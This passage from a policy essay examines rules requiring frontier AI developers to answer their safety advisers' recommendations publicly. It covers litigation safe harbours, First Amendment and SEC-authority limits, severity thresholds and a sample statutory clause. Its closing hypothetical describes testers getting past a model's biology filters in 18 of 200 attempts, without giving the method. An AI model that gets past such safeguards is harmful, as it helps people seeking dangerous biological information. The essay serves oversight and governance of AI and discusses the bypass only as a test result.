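Still, the fear of litigation may do more damage than litigation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that sharing board minutes and incident reports may expose them to legal demands, which makes developers reluctant to share them. It suggests that evaluators agree in advance to tell the developer about any such demand, where the law allows, and to seek court protection for sensitive material.

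Legislators could go further and create a safe harbour for developers' explanations. American aviation already has a similar protection, under which litigants may not use the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. Protecting developers' explanations in this way would remove much of the reason to write them evasively. But injured people might lose their best evidence, and a developer could disclose a damaging fact mainly to keep it out of court. Brundage and colleagues, writing about auditors and safety researchers, want safe harbours that avoid such a gap in liability.

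A reasonable compromise would stop plaintiffs from using the explanation to prove negligence but let them use the recommendation, the test results and the company's emails. The company would lose nothing by explaining itself candidly, but it could still be held liable for what it did.

A rule would need a separate provision for legal privilege that lets a company keep its lawyers' advice about a recommendation private, but not the recommendation itself. Requiring a signed report from the safety group before every launch, even if the group has nothing to recommend, would also help. Staff who had been told to raise concerns only in conversation would then have to sign a document saying that they had no recommendation.

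### The limits of American law

Two legal questions arise in the United States: who has the power to make such a rule, and whether the First Amendment permits it.

The stock exchange Nasdaq proposed a comply-or-explain rule for board diversity, which would have required its listed companies to have at least two directors from specified groups or explain why they did not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve exchanges' rules, approved this one in 2021, partly because investors wanted to know companies' reasons. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that approval in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC* (2024). The majority held that a rule must have some connection to the problems Congress meant the securities law to address, such as fraud, manipulation and barriers to competition, and that disclosure alone is not enough.

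According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority also thought that the rule was significant enough to require clearer authority from Congress and that it intruded on an area that belongs to state law. BCLP's *Nasdaq Concedes Invalidation of Board Diversity Rule by Divided Fifth Circuit* reports that the judges split nine to eight and that Nasdaq said it would not seek further review.

The court did not reach the constitutional arguments, so its ruling does not invalidate comply-or-explain rules in general. But it suggests that if the SEC imposed an AI safety rule under its general disclosure power, it would risk having the rule struck down. Congress or a state legislature would have to write the duty into law.

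The legislature would then face the First Amendment, which limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that forbid it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
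- The most lenient test applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". Most laws pass it.

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the most difficult precedent for a duty to give reasons. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and ordered a halt to enforcement of those provisions. It accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but held that its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind". It suggested that a state might more narrowly require a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals, but did not say that such a law would survive. By the same reasoning, a law could more safely require a developer to disclose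 that it had declined a recommendation than to explain why.

Courts have applied the case's reasoning beyond politically charged opinions, so it might also cover more technical advice, such as advice about a biology filter. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe another decision that blocked a law requiring online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, and others that rejected cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the danger, as experts do about AI risk.

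Other cases are more favorable to disclosure rules. Courts have applied the lenient test to a federal rule that made companies disclose their reasons for buying back shares. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit cleared the way for Oregon to enforce a law requiring drug companies to disclose when and why their prices change, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Oregon Drug Pricing Transparency Law Remains In Effect*. The legal newsletter Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you* concludes that in the Ninth Circuit, a duty to report to the government now faces strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement. In February 2026 the drug companies' trade association asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision.

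A challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to a California law shows how these precedents apply to AI. The law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it, finding that it probably regulates commercial speech because the information helps people compare products. But the judge treated the summary as a direct disclosure to the public, which courts treat less favourably than a report to the government, as PPC Land explains. The judge applied the intermediate test and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The appeal was still pending in July, when California's attorney general filed a defence of the law (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

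Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments, to tie disclosures to products, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue. A comply-or-explain rule would follow this advice by having companies send their full reasons to a regulator and build their public statements around the facts of what the adviser recommended, what the company did and what evidence it used. The duty to publish reasons should be in a separate provision, so that a court could strike it down and leave the rest in force. Some legal risk would remain even then. A voluntary promise by the developer would avoid that risk, but the developer could withdraw the promise.

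### Too many recommendations

Three reviewers made 22 recommendations about gpt-oss. A developer that received that many on each of ten models a year would have to answer 220, and few readers would find a recommendation about weapons among those about graphs. Managers might also treat the answers as paperwork and delegate them.

A severity threshold would help, but the adviser should decide which recommendations meet it, because developers would be tempted to call awkward ones minor. Advisers may overstate severity to protect themselves. Publishing the share of recommendations that each adviser marks as serious would reveal any adviser that marks nearly all of them.

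A rule could use Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk as its threshold. An adviser can seldom show that one weak filter would lead to a disaster of that size, so the test should be whether refusing the recommendation would materially raise the risk of one. This would leave out advice on many real but smaller harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a vulnerable user. A legislature could lower the threshold later if the number of answers proved manageable.

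### A revised clause

A workable version of the sample clause has to be longer:

> 1. **Advisers.** This rule covers a frontier developer's internal safety group, its external safety reviewers and any auditor or verifier that the law requires. Before the developer releases a new model, begins using one widely inside the company or weakens a major safeguard, it must obtain a signed report from its safety group. The report must list the group's recommendations or state that it has none. Any covered adviser may also make recommendations without being asked.
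> 2. **Threshold.** An adviser must mark a recommendation as serious if it believes that declining it would materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The developer may dispute the mark but must still answer. For other recommendations, the developer publishes how many it received, accepted and declined each year.
> 3. **Deadline.** The developer must answer a serious recommendation within 30 days of receiving it, and before taking the step that the recommendation concerns. If it has not decided within 30 days, the recommendation counts as declined.
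> 4. **Content.** The chief executive must sign the answer. It must quote the recommendation and state what the developer will do instead, its reasons, the evidence for them, the remaining risk and the date on which it will review the decision.
> 5. **Recipients.** The adviser, the board and the regulator receive the full answer at once. The developer publishes it within 30 days of the decision. It may remove details that would help someone cause serious harm or would reveal a trade secret, but not the existence of the recommendation or the general nature of its reasons. The adviser states whether the removals matter to the dispute.
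> 6. **Tracking.** An evaluator chosen by the regulator keeps a public register of whether the developer has done what it promised and whether the evidence supports its reasons. The evaluator updates each entry every three months until closing it.
> 7. **Penalties.** The developer pays up to $1 million a day for failing to answer a serious recommendation, concealing one or knowingly making a materially false statement. There is no penalty for declining a recommendation. Plaintiffs may not use the published answer to prove negligence, but they may use the underlying evidence.

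The first provision's list of occasions addresses a weakness in Meta's arrangement, which lets the company make its largest decisions without asking its advisers. The third provision's second deadline copies the main strength of ministerial directions. This deadline does not give the adviser a veto, because the chief executive can sign the answer and launch on the same day.

Under the sixth provision, the regulator picks the evaluator so that a developer cannot replace one that grades it poorly. The daily penalty matches the maximum in the FRONTIER Act. Illinois's limit of $1 million for a first violation would be a small expense for a company with billions in revenue. As under German law, the penalty applies to false statements, and nobody has to prove in court that a reason was unwise.

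### A launch under the revised clause

The hypothetical developer introduced at the beginning plans to release its model on 15 March. On 1 March its safety group reports that testers got past the biology filters in 18 of 200 attempts. The group recommends postponing the release until engineers have reduced that number to two or fewer, which it expects to take a month, and marks the recommendation as serious. It also makes five minor recommendations, which will appear only in the yearly totals.

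On 10 March the chief executive signs a response rejecting the delay. In it, the company says that most of the successful attempts produced information already in textbooks, and that until the new filters are ready it will answer advanced biology questions only for customers whose identity it has checked. The company concedes that a determined user might pass the check, and sets a review for 20 April. The board's safety committee asks to see the transcripts and lets the decision stand. The regulator also has the full response but has no power under this rule to stop the release, which goes ahead on 15 March.

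The public version appears on 9 April without the method that defeated the filters. The safety group notes that the omission does not affect the dispute. By then the evaluator has tested the identity check and found that it works in the company's app but not for businesses that reach the model through their own software. The evaluator records the promised safeguard as incomplete, and the company closes the gap within a week. On 20 April the new filters let through three attempts in 200. The safety group had asked for no more than two, so the entry stays open.

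The rule did not prevent the release, and for several weeks some customers could use the model without the promised check. If the chief executive knew about the gap when signing the answer, the company would face a penalty for a false statement. If not, the company would owe nothing, and the register would show that the safeguard it had relied on in refusing the delay was not fully in place at launch.
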